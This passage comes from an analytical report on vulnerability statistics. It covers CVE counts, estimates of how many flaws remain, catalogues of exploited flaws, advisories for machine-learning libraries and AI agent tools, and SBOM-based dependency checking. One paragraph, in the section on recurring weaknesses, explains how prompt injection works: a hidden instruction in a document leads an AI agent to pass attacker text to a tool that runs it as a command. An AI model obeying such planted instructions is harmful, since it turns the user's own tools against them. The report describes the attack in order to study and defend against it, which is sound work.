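| 10 | 5,671 | 1,134 |

Discoveries double immediately, then gradually fall back towards 1,000 a year as the number of remaining flaws drops towards 5,000. Someone looking only at the count would see the same figure before and after the surge and might conclude that the searching achieved nothing.

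Curl may be at an early stage of this process. Heavy searching still finds flaws in it, but the vulnerabilities from Anthropic's November scan were all low severity, which suggests that serious ones may be getting harder to find.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one searcher finds 80 flaws, another finds 60, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second searcher found 12 of the first searcher's 80, or 15 percent. If that searcher is equally likely to find any flaw in the program, the 60 finds should also be 15 percent of the total, which makes the total 400. The general formula is:

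estimated total = (first searcher's finds × second searcher's finds) ÷ shared finds

Together, the searchers found 128 different flaws, so about 272 would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

The estimate is usually too low because both searchers tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find and 900 are hard. Each searcher finds half of the easy flaws and 2 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 68. They have about 25 finds in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives roughly 180 flaws instead of 1,000. Two AI tools built on similar models could make the estimate especially low if they overlook the same flaws.

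Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If the searchers divide the code between them, they will find few of the same flaws even if few remain undiscovered. The same happens if nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe one flaw, or if the maintainers fix the first searcher's flaws before the second begins. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With 8 shared flaws instead of 12, it would be 600, and with 16 it would be 300.

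The public figures from 2026 rarely meet these conditions. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, for instance, are flaws that others also found, but nobody knows how many flaws others have found in the same code. AISLE began searching curl after other tools had prompted fixes. To get a usable estimate, a maintainer could give two teams the same version of the code for the same period and keep their results separate until both had finished.

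### Exploited flaws are also increasing

The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure of danger than the number that exist. Google, CISA and VulnCheck publish widely cited counts of these flaws. CISA's count comes from its KEV catalogue, and VulnCheck's comes from a larger catalogue that it also calls KEV.

Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives monthly averages of 10.5 and 18. That is a 71 percent increase, well short of the "almost 100%" in its subheading.

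CISA added 187 vulnerabilities to KEV in 2023 and 186 in 2024, although the CVE catalogue grew by 38 percent between those years, according to Cisco Talos' *Enough Ripples, And You Change The Tide*. Additions rose to 245 in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, which projected 290 to 300 for 2026. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* found additions roughly level with 2025 in the first quarter, but by the end of September they were 37 percent above the previous year's, according to Rosendahl (2026) in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*. If that growth lasts all year, the total will be about 336, so Trend Micro's projection now looks too low. Each KEV entry includes the date CISA added it, so anyone can download the catalogue and recount the additions by month.

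VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous six months.

Each count covers different months, so the fairest comparison sets each one beside the growth in CVE records over the same months:

| Count of exploited flaws | Periods compared | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in CVE records |
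|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 and January–August 2026, monthly averages | 67% | 79% |
| CISA KEV | January–September of 2025 and 2026 | 37% | 105% |
| VulnCheck KEV | July–December 2025 and January–June 2026 | 10% | 45% |

The figure for growth in records in Google's row comes from Epoch AI's monthly totals, and the other two come from Talos and VulnCheck. All three counts of exploited flaws rose, but more slowly than the catalogue. VulnCheck's growth is the smallest, probably in part because its period ended just before records began to rise steeply.

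### What a steady share means

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck described the exploited share in November as stable at about 1.4 percent. If the share stayed the same while the total number of records doubled, attackers would be using twice as many flaws. For example, 1.4 percent of 50,000 records is 700 exploited flaws, and 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400.

VulnCheck's share has been falling over a longer period. It was 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9 percent for the first half of 2025 and 1.4 percent for the first half of 2026. Between those last two periods, the share fell by about a quarter, but the number of exploited flaws rose by about 14 percent. That rise is measured from about 434 flaws in the first half of 2025, which is the 884 VulnCheck added that year minus the roughly 450 it added in the second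 half.

The share was also probably no longer 1.4 percent in November. VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 records in the middle of that month, so 1.4 percent would be about 1,400 exploited flaws. There were 495 in the first six months, so reaching that total would have required about 900 more in the next four and a half. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's catalogue with CISA's and two others, had only 674 new listings by the end of August. The November statement more likely repeated the figure for the first half of the year or used a different definition.

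Google's count is a clearer example of a steady share. Its 127 exploited flaws in 2025 were 0.27 percent of the records in Epoch AI's table, and its 141 from January to August 2026 were 0.25 percent, but the number of exploited flaws per month rose by two-thirds.

Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds records without changing how active attackers are, so the share falls even if nothing else changes. This is a good reason to look at the two numbers separately, but Zero Day Clock goes too far in treating its count of exploited flaws as free of the same effect. VulnCheck links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites, after Patchstack and two other security companies began issuing CVE numbers for plugin flaws on a large scale. Attackers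 may well have used such flaws before, but a catalogue organised by CVE number had no entry for them.

### Why the published shares disagree

Published figures for the share of flaws that attackers exploit differ almost twentyfold. The main reason is that they answer different questions. For 2025, dividing each count by Epoch AI's 47,801 records gives these shares:

| What counts as exploited | Flaws | Share of 2025's records |
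|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws in Google's count | 127 | 0.3% |
| Flaws CISA added to KEV | 245 | 0.5% |
| Flaws VulnCheck added to its KEV that had 2025 numbers | 422 | 0.9% |
| All flaws VulnCheck added to its KEV | 884 | 1.8% |

Trend Micro, citing the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, reports that about 5 percent of all published flaws ever show signs of exploitation. This is the highest of the five figures because it covers a flaw's whole life rather than one year.

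The two VulnCheck rows describe the same year and the same catalogue. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 47.7 percent of the 884 flaws it added, or 422, had 2025 numbers. CyberScoop divided those 422 by the number of new records that year and reported that attackers had exploited 1 percent of the new flaws. Using all 884 doubles the share, but many of those flaws are older and are not among the year's new records. The 1 percent figure is a better estimate of how often a new flaw is attacked in its first year, while the larger share better reflects how many flaws newly needed attention.

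Older flaws make up a large part of the total. VulnCheck gives the age of each of the 495 flaws when evidence of exploitation first appeared:

| Time since the CVE record appeared | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No record yet, or less than a day | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

Almost a third of the flaws had been public for over a year. Rosendahl similarly found that a third of the entries in CISA's catalogue had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier, and took this as a sign that organisations are slow to install fixes. Organisations' exposure depends on that delay as well as on how many new flaws appear.

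The delay before exploitation also makes the share of recent flaws known to be exploited look too low. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE record to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For many of the flaws published in autumn 2026, evidence of attacks would not yet have appeared by early December. The drop in the median may partly reflect the surge in new flaws, which gave attackers many more to choose from. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

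### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

SecurityWeek reported that, in Google's analysis, flaws discovered with AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer over a network. This is among the worst things a flaw can permit. Google also found that low-risk flaws were becoming less common and moderate-risk flaws more common.

High-risk disclosures in Google's count rose from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August. Google reserves the label for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and without major obstacles, usually on a wide scale, with a direct effect on security. Their share of monthly disclosures rose from 2.6 to 3.3 percent, so most of the increase came from the larger total. Google attributes the increase to a wider range of affected suppliers and to suppliers that publish many flaws at once.

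VulnCheck's evidence seems to suggest the opposite. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws on its list of AI-assisted finds, a rate VulnCheck describes as close to that for all flaws. The list combines Garrity's record of Anthropic's findings with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

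The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the overall 1.4 percent includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting in 2026, while most of the AI-found flaws are probably recent. Excluding flaws more than a year old lowers the overall figure to 347 of 34,903, or 1 percent, though some of those 347 were published in 2025. On this rough comparison, attackers exploited AI-found flaws slightly more often than other recent ones. But with only 14 exploited AI-found flaws, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so the data are consistent with no difference or a moderate one in either direction.

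A flaw that AI finds can become dangerous. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more groups followed within the first week. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things.

Google thinks attackers may be using AI mainly to exploit flaws that are already public, by comparing a program before and after a fix to see what changed. It says the rise in exploitation comes from this rather than from a large increase in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the supplier knows about them. The monthly averages only partly support this. Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, which Woollacott calls a marginal increase. The remaining exploited flaws, which were already public, grew much faster, from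 2.5 a month to 7, but zero-days still account for 3 of the 7.5 additional exploited flaws a month.

Most newly published flaws have no known attacks. Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. By Talos's count, attackers had exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's. Talos counted soon after each release, so the number of exploited flaws could still grow.

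### Biases in counts of exploitation

A flaw enters these counts only after someone notices an attack, identifies the flaw behind it and tells others. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 zero-days in 2025 and warns that its figures cover only detected and disclosed zero-days. An attacker who tries the same flaw against every website will be noticed quickly, but a careful one who chooses a few valuable targets may escape notice for years.

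The contents of the catalogues therefore depend on who is watching and where. VulnCheck credits 79 sources with being first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. Patchstack was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19. A third of the 495 flaws were in systems for managing websites, including WordPress and its plugins. These systems attract many attacks, but companies such as Patchstack also specialise in watching them.

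CISA's catalogue leaves out many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck runs canaries, which are real, deliberately vulnerable computers connected to the internet to see who attacks them. It saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against these machines, and CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to its catalogue. VulnCheck benefits commercially from gaps in a free government list, but an attack on a working machine is strong evidence that someone is using the flaw.

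A case from November shows how far the catalogues can differ. OpenEMR is an open-source medical records system that, by its developers' estimate, serves over 200 million patients. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a large batch of CVE records for it and put vulnerable copies online in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attacks began the next day. Over 23 days, the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attackers used eight flaws, six of them new, and they stole database passwords and installed backdoors. VulnCheck's catalogue gained eight entries, while CISA's had none as of 4 December.

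The eight entries also don't show the size of the campaign. A catalogue lists a flaw once whether attackers use it against one hospital or ten thousand, so the number of entries can stay flat while the number of victims grows. The reverse can also happen if attackers try many flaws and rarely succeed.

Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the flaws being numbered, so publication may have prompted the attacks. But VulnCheck set up its copies only after publishing the records, so it could not have seen any earlier attacks.

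### Inferences a count permits and forbids

With duplicates merged and rejected records removed, a count of vulnerability records is good evidence for:

- the amount of work reaching CNAs, curators and the people who read advisories
- the minimum number of flaws that were present in a piece of software
- a change in one organisation's output, and the month to examine for a new rule or tool
- a slowdown in discoveries within a fixed body of old code, if the age of each flaw and the effort spent searching are known

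The count alone does not justify concluding that:

- a product with more records is less safe than one with fewer
- programmers are writing worse code because the total rose, or have run out of flaws because it fell
- attacks are becoming rarer because the exploited share is falling
- a flaw is safe to ignore because it is missing from KEV

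## Comparing counts for machine-learning libraries and AI tools

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted the known flaws in the packages that 52 open-source language models depend on. They took most of the models from a review of 395 research papers and added seven popular ones, such as ChatGLM and Qwen. They then read the code in each model's GitHub repository to see which Python packages it loads, and found 482 packages, including 94 that come with Python itself. Snyk's vulnerability database listed 890 flaws in these packages.

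### The peak of 2021

The number of flaws disclosed each year rose to 78 in 2020 and 239 in 2021, then declined. TensorFlow, Google's framework for building and running neural networks, accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws, or 84 percent, so the totals alone are not good evidence that AI software as a whole had a bad year and then became safer.

TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws over the whole period. Django is for building websites and Ansible is for configuring servers, so neither is AI software. They are in the sample because at least one of the 52 repositories loads them.

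Liu and colleagues also attribute 91.1 percent of the flaws to machine-learning packages, which is hard to reconcile with the other totals. At that share, Django and Ansible would have at most 79 flaws combined, so TensorFlow would have at least 553. TensorFlow's developers published only 424 advisories from 2020 to 2023, and few people reported flaws in any of these packages before that. The 91.1 percent probably covers only some of the packages.

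Half of the flaws had been present for more than 56.2 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that people examine AI packages less closely. The difference may also come from how they measured a flaw's age, which they counted from the release of the first version that the database lists as affected. TensorFlow's advisories usually give only an upper limit on the affected versions, such as "< 2.5.0". If Snyk's database treats every earlier version as affected, even a recent mistake appears as old as TensorFlow. Tracing the faulty lines through each project's history, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did for other software, would give a better estimate.

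The study's most alarming figure is that 75.8 percent of the models with a configuration file (25 of 33) listed at least one vulnerable package version. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues say that 30 models had such files, which would make the share 83 percent. They counted a range of versions as vulnerable if any version in it had a known flaw. They could therefore count a line such as `transformers>=4.20` as vulnerable, even though a new installation would normally get the latest version.

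Exact version numbers are better evidence than version ranges because they determine what a user installs. Of the exact versions, 19.8 percent had known flaws, compared with 28.5 percent of the ranges. The configuration file for StarCoder, a model that writes code, specified exactly version 4.28.1 of transformers, which was vulnerable. Liu and colleagues did not check whether any of the models run the flawed code.

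### Who found TensorFlow's flaws

TensorFlow publishes a list of its advisories that names the people who reported each flaw. The entries for 2021 add up as follows:

| Reporter | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company | 90 | 45% |
| Baidu, a Chinese technology company | 84 | 42% |
| Both companies | 2 | 1% |
| TensorFlow's developers | 10 | 5% |
| People who posted publicly on GitHub | 10 | 5% |
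| Others | 4 | 2% |

Security teams at two companies therefore accounted for 88 percent of TensorFlow's peak. The list does not include their search methods, but its entries are very repetitive. Ten in a row, for example, are for divisions by zero in different parts of TFLite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, which suggests a systematic search for one kind of mistake.

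The method behind many of the 2022 reports is public. At least 42 of that year's 170 advisories credit researchers at Brown University, some of whom built an automatic testing tool that Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, describe. The tool takes advantage of the way TensorFlow and its main rival, PyTorch, divide their work. A programmer calls a function in Python, which passes the numbers to a kernel, a fast routine written in C++. (These kernels have nothing to do with the Linux kernel.) IvySyn tests them in four steps:

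1. It finds the kernels in the source code and adds test code around each one.
2. It runs the framework's own tests until one of them reaches a kernel.
3. It calls the kernel repeatedly with altered inputs of the right type, such as enormous or negative numbers, and records any crash.
4. It writes a short Python program that causes the same crash through a function that programmers can call.

One of the flaws was in a TensorFlow function that counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. When IvySyn gave it a huge negative number as a position in a table, the function tried to write to memory it should not have touched. By the time Christou and colleagues wrote their paper, IvySyn had found 61 new flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch, which led to 39 CVE numbers.

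*Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, 2023) reports 407 advisories for TensorFlow but only four CVE records for PyTorch. The researchers used 278 of the TensorFlow advisories. Four PyTorch records were too few to study, so they searched PyTorch's public bug reports by keyword and found 1,739 candidates. After reading these, they kept 98 that they considered related to security.

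A ratio of 278 to 98 is a little under three to one, while 407 to 4 is about a hundred to one. The smaller ratio is also unreliable, because the keywords included "slow" and "wrong result", so some of the 98 may have little to do with security, and nobody searched TensorFlow's ordinary bug reports in the same way. Still, it suggests that problems that became advisories in TensorFlow often remained ordinary bug reports in PyTorch. Christou and colleagues also say that PyTorch contains memory flaws similar to TensorFlow's.

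### Different definitions of a vulnerability

An older version of TensorFlow's security policy counted any bug as a vulnerability if it made the program access memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way". Under that rule, every crash that IvySyn could cause in TensorFlow was a candidate for an advisory, whether or not an attacker could reach it.

The current policy is much narrower. TensorFlow now accepts memory corruption as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". It asks anyone who reports such a flaw to demonstrate an attack on one of Alphabet's published models. The edit-counting flaw would qualify only if some ordinary model passed a user's data to that function without checking it first. Many of the 2021 advisories would probably not qualify.

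TensorFlow published 34 advisories in 2020, 200 in 2021, 170 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. In August 2026, the newest entries in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* were from 2024, although reports for open-source software overall were surging. Part of the fall may be due to the narrower policy, but it is unclear when the policy took effect. Researchers may also have turned to newer software, or found most of the flaws their tools could detect.

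PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as distributed with version 2.6.0, is closer to TensorFlow's current policy than to TensorFlow's old one. It treats models as programs, so running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and any resulting harm doesn't count as a vulnerability in PyTorch. The policy has no general rule about crashes, and some crashes now have advisories. GitLab's *PyTorch* includes one for a crash in a function that shrinks arrays. An attacker can trigger this crash only with local access to the computer.

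TensorFlow's 200 advisories in 2021 are weak evidence that PyTorch was safer, because two companies were searching TensorFlow intensively and its developers were willing to publish almost any crash as a vulnerability. A fair comparison would require running the same tests on both frameworks and judging the results by the same definition of a vulnerability.

Rankings of AI software rarely make such adjustments. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine-learning repositories and found vulnerabilities most prominent in TensorFlow, OpenCV, Notebook and NumPy. It lists the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim among the dependencies causing the most severe problems. The TensorFlow and Linux kernel teams have both published reports of a great many bugs without showing that attackers can use them.

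### AI tools in the advisories of 2026

By 2026, most attention had moved from frameworks such as TensorFlow to tools built around language models. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, a study by the security company Safety, examined all 1,352 reviewed, non-withdrawn advisories that GitHub published for PyPI packages from January to June 2026. AI tools accounted for 16 percent of the advisories in January and 34 percent in June.

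PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, had 120 of the 347 advisories for AI tools, including 38 published on 18 June. Without PraisonAI, the monthly number still rose from 16 to 47, spread over 20 projects, which is good evidence that one project did not cause the whole increase. But AI tools' 34 percent share of June's advisories includes PraisonAI's burst, so it overstates their share in an ordinary month.

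Costa selected AI tools by name, and the choice was sometimes difficult. For example, n8n and Budibase are general tools for automating office work, but their makers began to promote them for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Costa counts both as AI tools.

GitHub's totals make the size of Costa's samples plausible. GitHub reviewed roughly 700 Python and 600 npm advisories in all of 2025, while Costa counted 1,352 and 2,135 in half a year. The increase fits with GitHub's record month in May 2026. These totals cannot confirm the 34 percent, because they do not separate AI tools from other software. Anyone can check that figure by sorting the packages in GitHub's reviewed PyPI advisories for those six months into AI tools and everything else, though a different list of AI tools would give a different share.

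### One project on npm

OpenClaw, the program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, dominates the figures for JavaScript even more. It had 550 of the 710 advisories for AI tools on npm in the first half of 2026, according to Costa, in *npm's AI Severity Number Doesn't Mean What It Looks Like*. That was a quarter of all npm advisories. Some of the figures below are Costa's, and the rest follow from them by subtraction:

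| npm packages, January–June 2026 | Advisories | High or critical | No CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tools | 710 | 44.5% | 19.9% |
| OpenClaw | 550 | 38.5% | 22.0% |
| AI tools except OpenClaw | 160 | 65.0% | 12.5% |
| Everything that is not an AI tool | 1,425 | 54.7% | 13.6% |

Flaws in AI tools look milder than those in other npm packages when OpenClaw is included, but more severe when it is excluded. The average that includes OpenClaw is correct for the advisories as a whole, but it mainly reflects OpenClaw. The average without it is a better guide to AI tools in general.

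Even the second result depends on very few projects. n8n, Flowise and Budibase supplied 156 of the remaining 160 advisories. Leaving out any one of the three gives a high-or-critical share between 60 and 75 percent, still above the 54.7 percent for other packages, so the difference does not come from any single project. Costa also tried a stricter definition that excludes both n8n and Budibase, which raised the share to 70.2 percent. This adds little evidence, because all 40 remaining high or critical advisories were for Flowise.

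On PyPI, 71 percent of the advisories for AI tools were high or critical, compared with 45 percent for other packages. Leaving out PraisonAI, the largest project, lowers the figure for AI tools to about 65 percent, because 83 percent of its advisories were high or critical. Leaving out OpenClaw raises the npm figure to the same level. The match is partly luck, since the npm figure without OpenClaw covers so few projects, but published flaws in AI tools appear to be more severe than average on both registries.

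Costa thinks OpenClaw's flaws have lower ratings mainly because people run it on their own machines. One flaw let an attacker tamper with the program's internal settings, but only if the attacker already had permission to change its debugging options. In a service that many customers share, an ordinary account might have been enough. Costa acknowledges that the maintainers' scoring habits could also have lowered the ratings.

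OpenClaw's advisories came in bursts, with 102 on 3 March alone, which suggests that someone examined the code systematically. Such a search finds minor flaws as well as serious ones. The project had released fixes for 541 of the 550 flaws. Its high count therefore partly reflects thorough searching and maintainers who publish the flaws people find.

The last column of the table undermines another of Costa's conclusions, that AI advisories on npm are more likely than others to lack a CVE number. This matters commercially because Safety sells a database that includes flaws without one. The gap comes entirely from OpenClaw, whose maintainers had turned down VulnCheck's offer of CVE numbers earlier in the year. The other AI tools lacked a number slightly less often than ordinary packages did. On PyPI the gap is wider, at 20 percent against 10 percent, but Costa does not give the PyPI figure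 with PraisonAI excluded.

### Which weaknesses recur

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, chose their advisories by searching for words instead of projects. They looked through GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "gpt", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. Then they read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to see what each one was for:

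| Type of package | Packages | Advisories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around language models | 84 | 226 | vLLM, LangChain |
| Useful with language models, but also without them | 16 | 34 | Keras, n8n |
| Unrelated to language models | 33 | 35 | Wasmtime, Directus |

The word search alone would have overstated the total by at least 13 percent, since 35 of its 295 results had nothing to do with language models. It would also have missed advisories that used none of the chosen words. n8n is in the middle group here, while Costa counts it as an AI tool. It had 83 advisories in six months, enough for that choice to change the results.

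Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of programming mistake. The most common weaknesses in the 295 advisories were these:

| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 |
| Command injection | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |

The injection flaws occur when a program builds code or a command from text that an attacker can add instructions to. In cross-site scripting, the attacker adds a script to a web page. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder the program is supposed to use. Deserialization turns a stored file back into program objects, and this can run code if the format is unsafe. All of these problems were well known long before language models.

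Language models give attackers new ways to reach such flaws. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read. The model then includes the attacker's text when it calls a tool, and the tool runs the text as a command. The programming mistake is ordinary command injection, and the advisory classifies it that way. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues read a random sample of 100 to find out. They found 18 that involved prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes what a model does, and 20 in which a model had more freedom or permissions than was safe. Ten involved both.

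Many of the most common weaknesses Costa lists for 2026 are failures to check who is allowed to do what, such as letting an ordinary user claim an administrator's powers. About a third of the AI flaws on PyPI and 37 percent of OpenClaw's were of this general kind. None of the ten most common weaknesses in Shifat and colleagues' full sample is of this kind.

AI tools may have changed between 2025 and 2026, as more of them began to act on users' behalf. But OpenClaw and PraisonAI make up so much of Costa's data that the difference could also come from researchers searching those two projects intensively. The older figures have the same problem. TensorFlow had more flaws than any other package in Liu and colleagues' sample, and the most common type of flaw in the sample was denial of service (making a program crash or stop responding). A list of "typical AI flaws" can therefore depend heavily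 on which projects researchers search.

### Ray's disputed vulnerability

Ray is an open-source system for spreading AI work, such as training a model, over many computers. It accepts jobs over a network and runs the code they contain. For years it had no built-in way to check who was sending a job, so anyone who could connect to the part of Ray that accepts jobs could run commands on the machines. This was recorded in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

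Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run code, and Anyscale had told users in the documentation to keep it inside a strictly controlled network. The CVE record includes this objection.

Many users did not follow the advice. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for about seven months, stealing passwords and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and said some scanners did not warn about the flaw because its record was disputed. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own features to spread to other machines. By then, it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The same month, Ray's developers released version 2.52,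 which lets users require a secret token from anyone who connects.

PyTorch's tools for dividing work between computers also accept connections from anywhere and run what they receive without checks. The project warns users about this in its policy and does not treat it as a vulnerability. GitLab's copy of one advisory for these tools carries a notice that it was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". TensorFlow's server for distributed work has no login either, and its developers do not accept reports that depend on exposing it to an untrusted network.

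Ray's design therefore has a critical CVE record, while a similar design in PyTorch has a withdrawn advisory. Anyscale's position was reasonable for users who isolated their servers, but the attacks showed that many had not. For someone running Ray, keeping strangers from reaching the server matters much more than whether Anyscale calls the design a vulnerability.

### Rules for a fair comparison

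Anyone comparing AI packages by their published flaws should take these steps:

1. Compare software that does similar work. TensorFlow and PyTorch are a sensible pair, but TensorFlow and OpenClaw are not.
2. Publish the list of packages that count as AI software, and repeat the calculation without doubtful ones such as n8n.
3. Count each advisory once per project. By package name, the chat interface Open WebUI leads the PyPI ranking for early 2026 with 78 advisories, and PraisonAI's main package has 76. PraisonAI leads with 120 once its three packages are combined.
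4. Repeat the calculation without the largest project, then leave out each of the next few in turn. If the result reverses, report both versions.
5. Read the security policy that each project had at the time. If the policies differ, count only the flaws that would qualify under both.
6. Check who reported the flaws and on which days. When one or two teams supplied most of them, the total mainly measures how hard those teams searched.
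7. List disputed and withdrawn records separately, and note any known attacks. Ray's flaw adds at most one to a count, but attackers have used it for years.

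## Matching an AI system's packages to known flaws and choosing what to fix first

Someone who runs an AI system needs to find the published flaws in the exact packages it uses and fix the most dangerous ones first. The work has five steps:

1. List the system's components, with exact versions.
2. Match them to advisories.
3. Discard the matches that do not apply.
4. Rank the rest.
5. Check that each fix has reached the running system.

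Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to notice, because a flaw that never gets onto the list cannot be ranked or fixed.

### Listing the components

A Python project usually has a file naming the packages its programmers asked for, often with a loose range of versions. A lock file is more useful because it records the exact version of every package the installer chose, including transitive dependencies, which are packages that other packages need. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, gave lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects to Syft and Trivy, two tools that produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The tools produced identical lists, which matched the lock files completely.

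This perfect score shows only that the tools copy lock files correctly, because the researchers treated the lock file as the true list of packages. A package that someone installed by hand would be missing from both the lock file and the SBOM. The tools also produced empty SBOMs for npm's lock file, `package-lock.json`, and a scanner that receives an empty SBOM reports no flaws.

Only 23 of the 243 Python projects in the study included a lock file, and the researchers' script could create one for just 42 of the other 220. Zhou and colleagues blame incompatible build tools and suggest trying others, such as uv or pip-tools. But a lock file created today describes a new installation, which may differ from a system that has been running for months. For an existing system, a better starting point is `pip freeze`, which prints the names and versions of the packages in a Python environment.

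AI services often run from a container image, a bundle of files that includes the program, Python and parts of an operating system. Scanning the finished image finds operating-system packages that a Python lock file omits, but it misses anything the program downloads when it starts, such as plugins or models.

NVIDIA's libraries for running neural networks can be installed as Python packages, operating-system packages or loose files in the image, so one system may contain several copies. The GPU driver is normally installed on the host machine, not in the image. NVIDIA announces driver flaws in its own security bulletins, so the component list should include the driver's version and someone should read the bulletins.

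### SBOMs for AI

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 (2026), led jointly by Italy and Germany, published minimum elements for an AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM). According to CyberMaterial, the guidance calls for recording models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies. It is voluntary, and TechInformed reports that CISA wants people to use it alongside the general SBOM requirements because AI systems are still software. CISA and its partners updated those requirements in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026).

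Scanners find known flaws mostly through the software entries, because advisories rarely describe models or datasets in a way that scanners can match. Recording models and datasets is still useful, because if a model turns out to be malicious or badly flawed, its users can quickly find every system that contains it.

### Libraries inside Python packages

A list of Python packages leaves out the compiled libraries bundled inside them, such as the copy of libwebp in Pillow. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) searched the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI for such libraries. Only 1,878, about 2 percent, bundled one directly, but they affected 28 percent of PyPI through dependencies.

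The version number of a bundled library may not show whether it is vulnerable. About half of the bundled copies came from Linux distributions, which may already have patched them. For example, Debian 9's OpenSSL package is based on version 1.1.0l, but its eleventh revision includes fixes for 25 CVEs. A scanner that checks only for "1.1.0l" would report all 25.

The researchers' tool, PyXSieve, avoids this mistake by working out where each copy came from. Packaging tools rename a bundled library and change some of the information stored with it, but leave its executable code unchanged. PyXSieve computes a hash of that code and looks it up in a database of libraries from Linux packages. If it finds no match, it treats the library as one the package's maintainers compiled from the original source, and usually gets the version by calling a function in the library.

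PyXSieve produced no false alarms on 217 test libraries, while at least two-thirds of the alerts from each of four other tools were wrong. The test favours PyXSieve, because its hash matching supplied the correct answer for 188 of the 217. But a hash match requires identical code, so most of the errors counted against the other tools are probably real.

The researchers also looked for a path from each package's Python code to the vulnerable function. For one OpenSSL flaw from 2023, the numbers fell at each stage:

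| Stage | Python packages |
|---|---|
| Bundle the affected OpenSSL library | 241 |
| Look vulnerable from the original version number | 179 |
| Are vulnerable once distribution fixes are considered | 102 |
| Have a known path to the vulnerable function | 6 |

A team without a tool like PyXSieve can search its installed packages for files with `.so` in their names, which usually indicates a compiled library on Linux. A common packaging tool puts bundled copies of these libraries in folders whose names end in `.libs`. The first libraries to look up are those that read images, documents or network data.

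### Copied code: ShadowMQ

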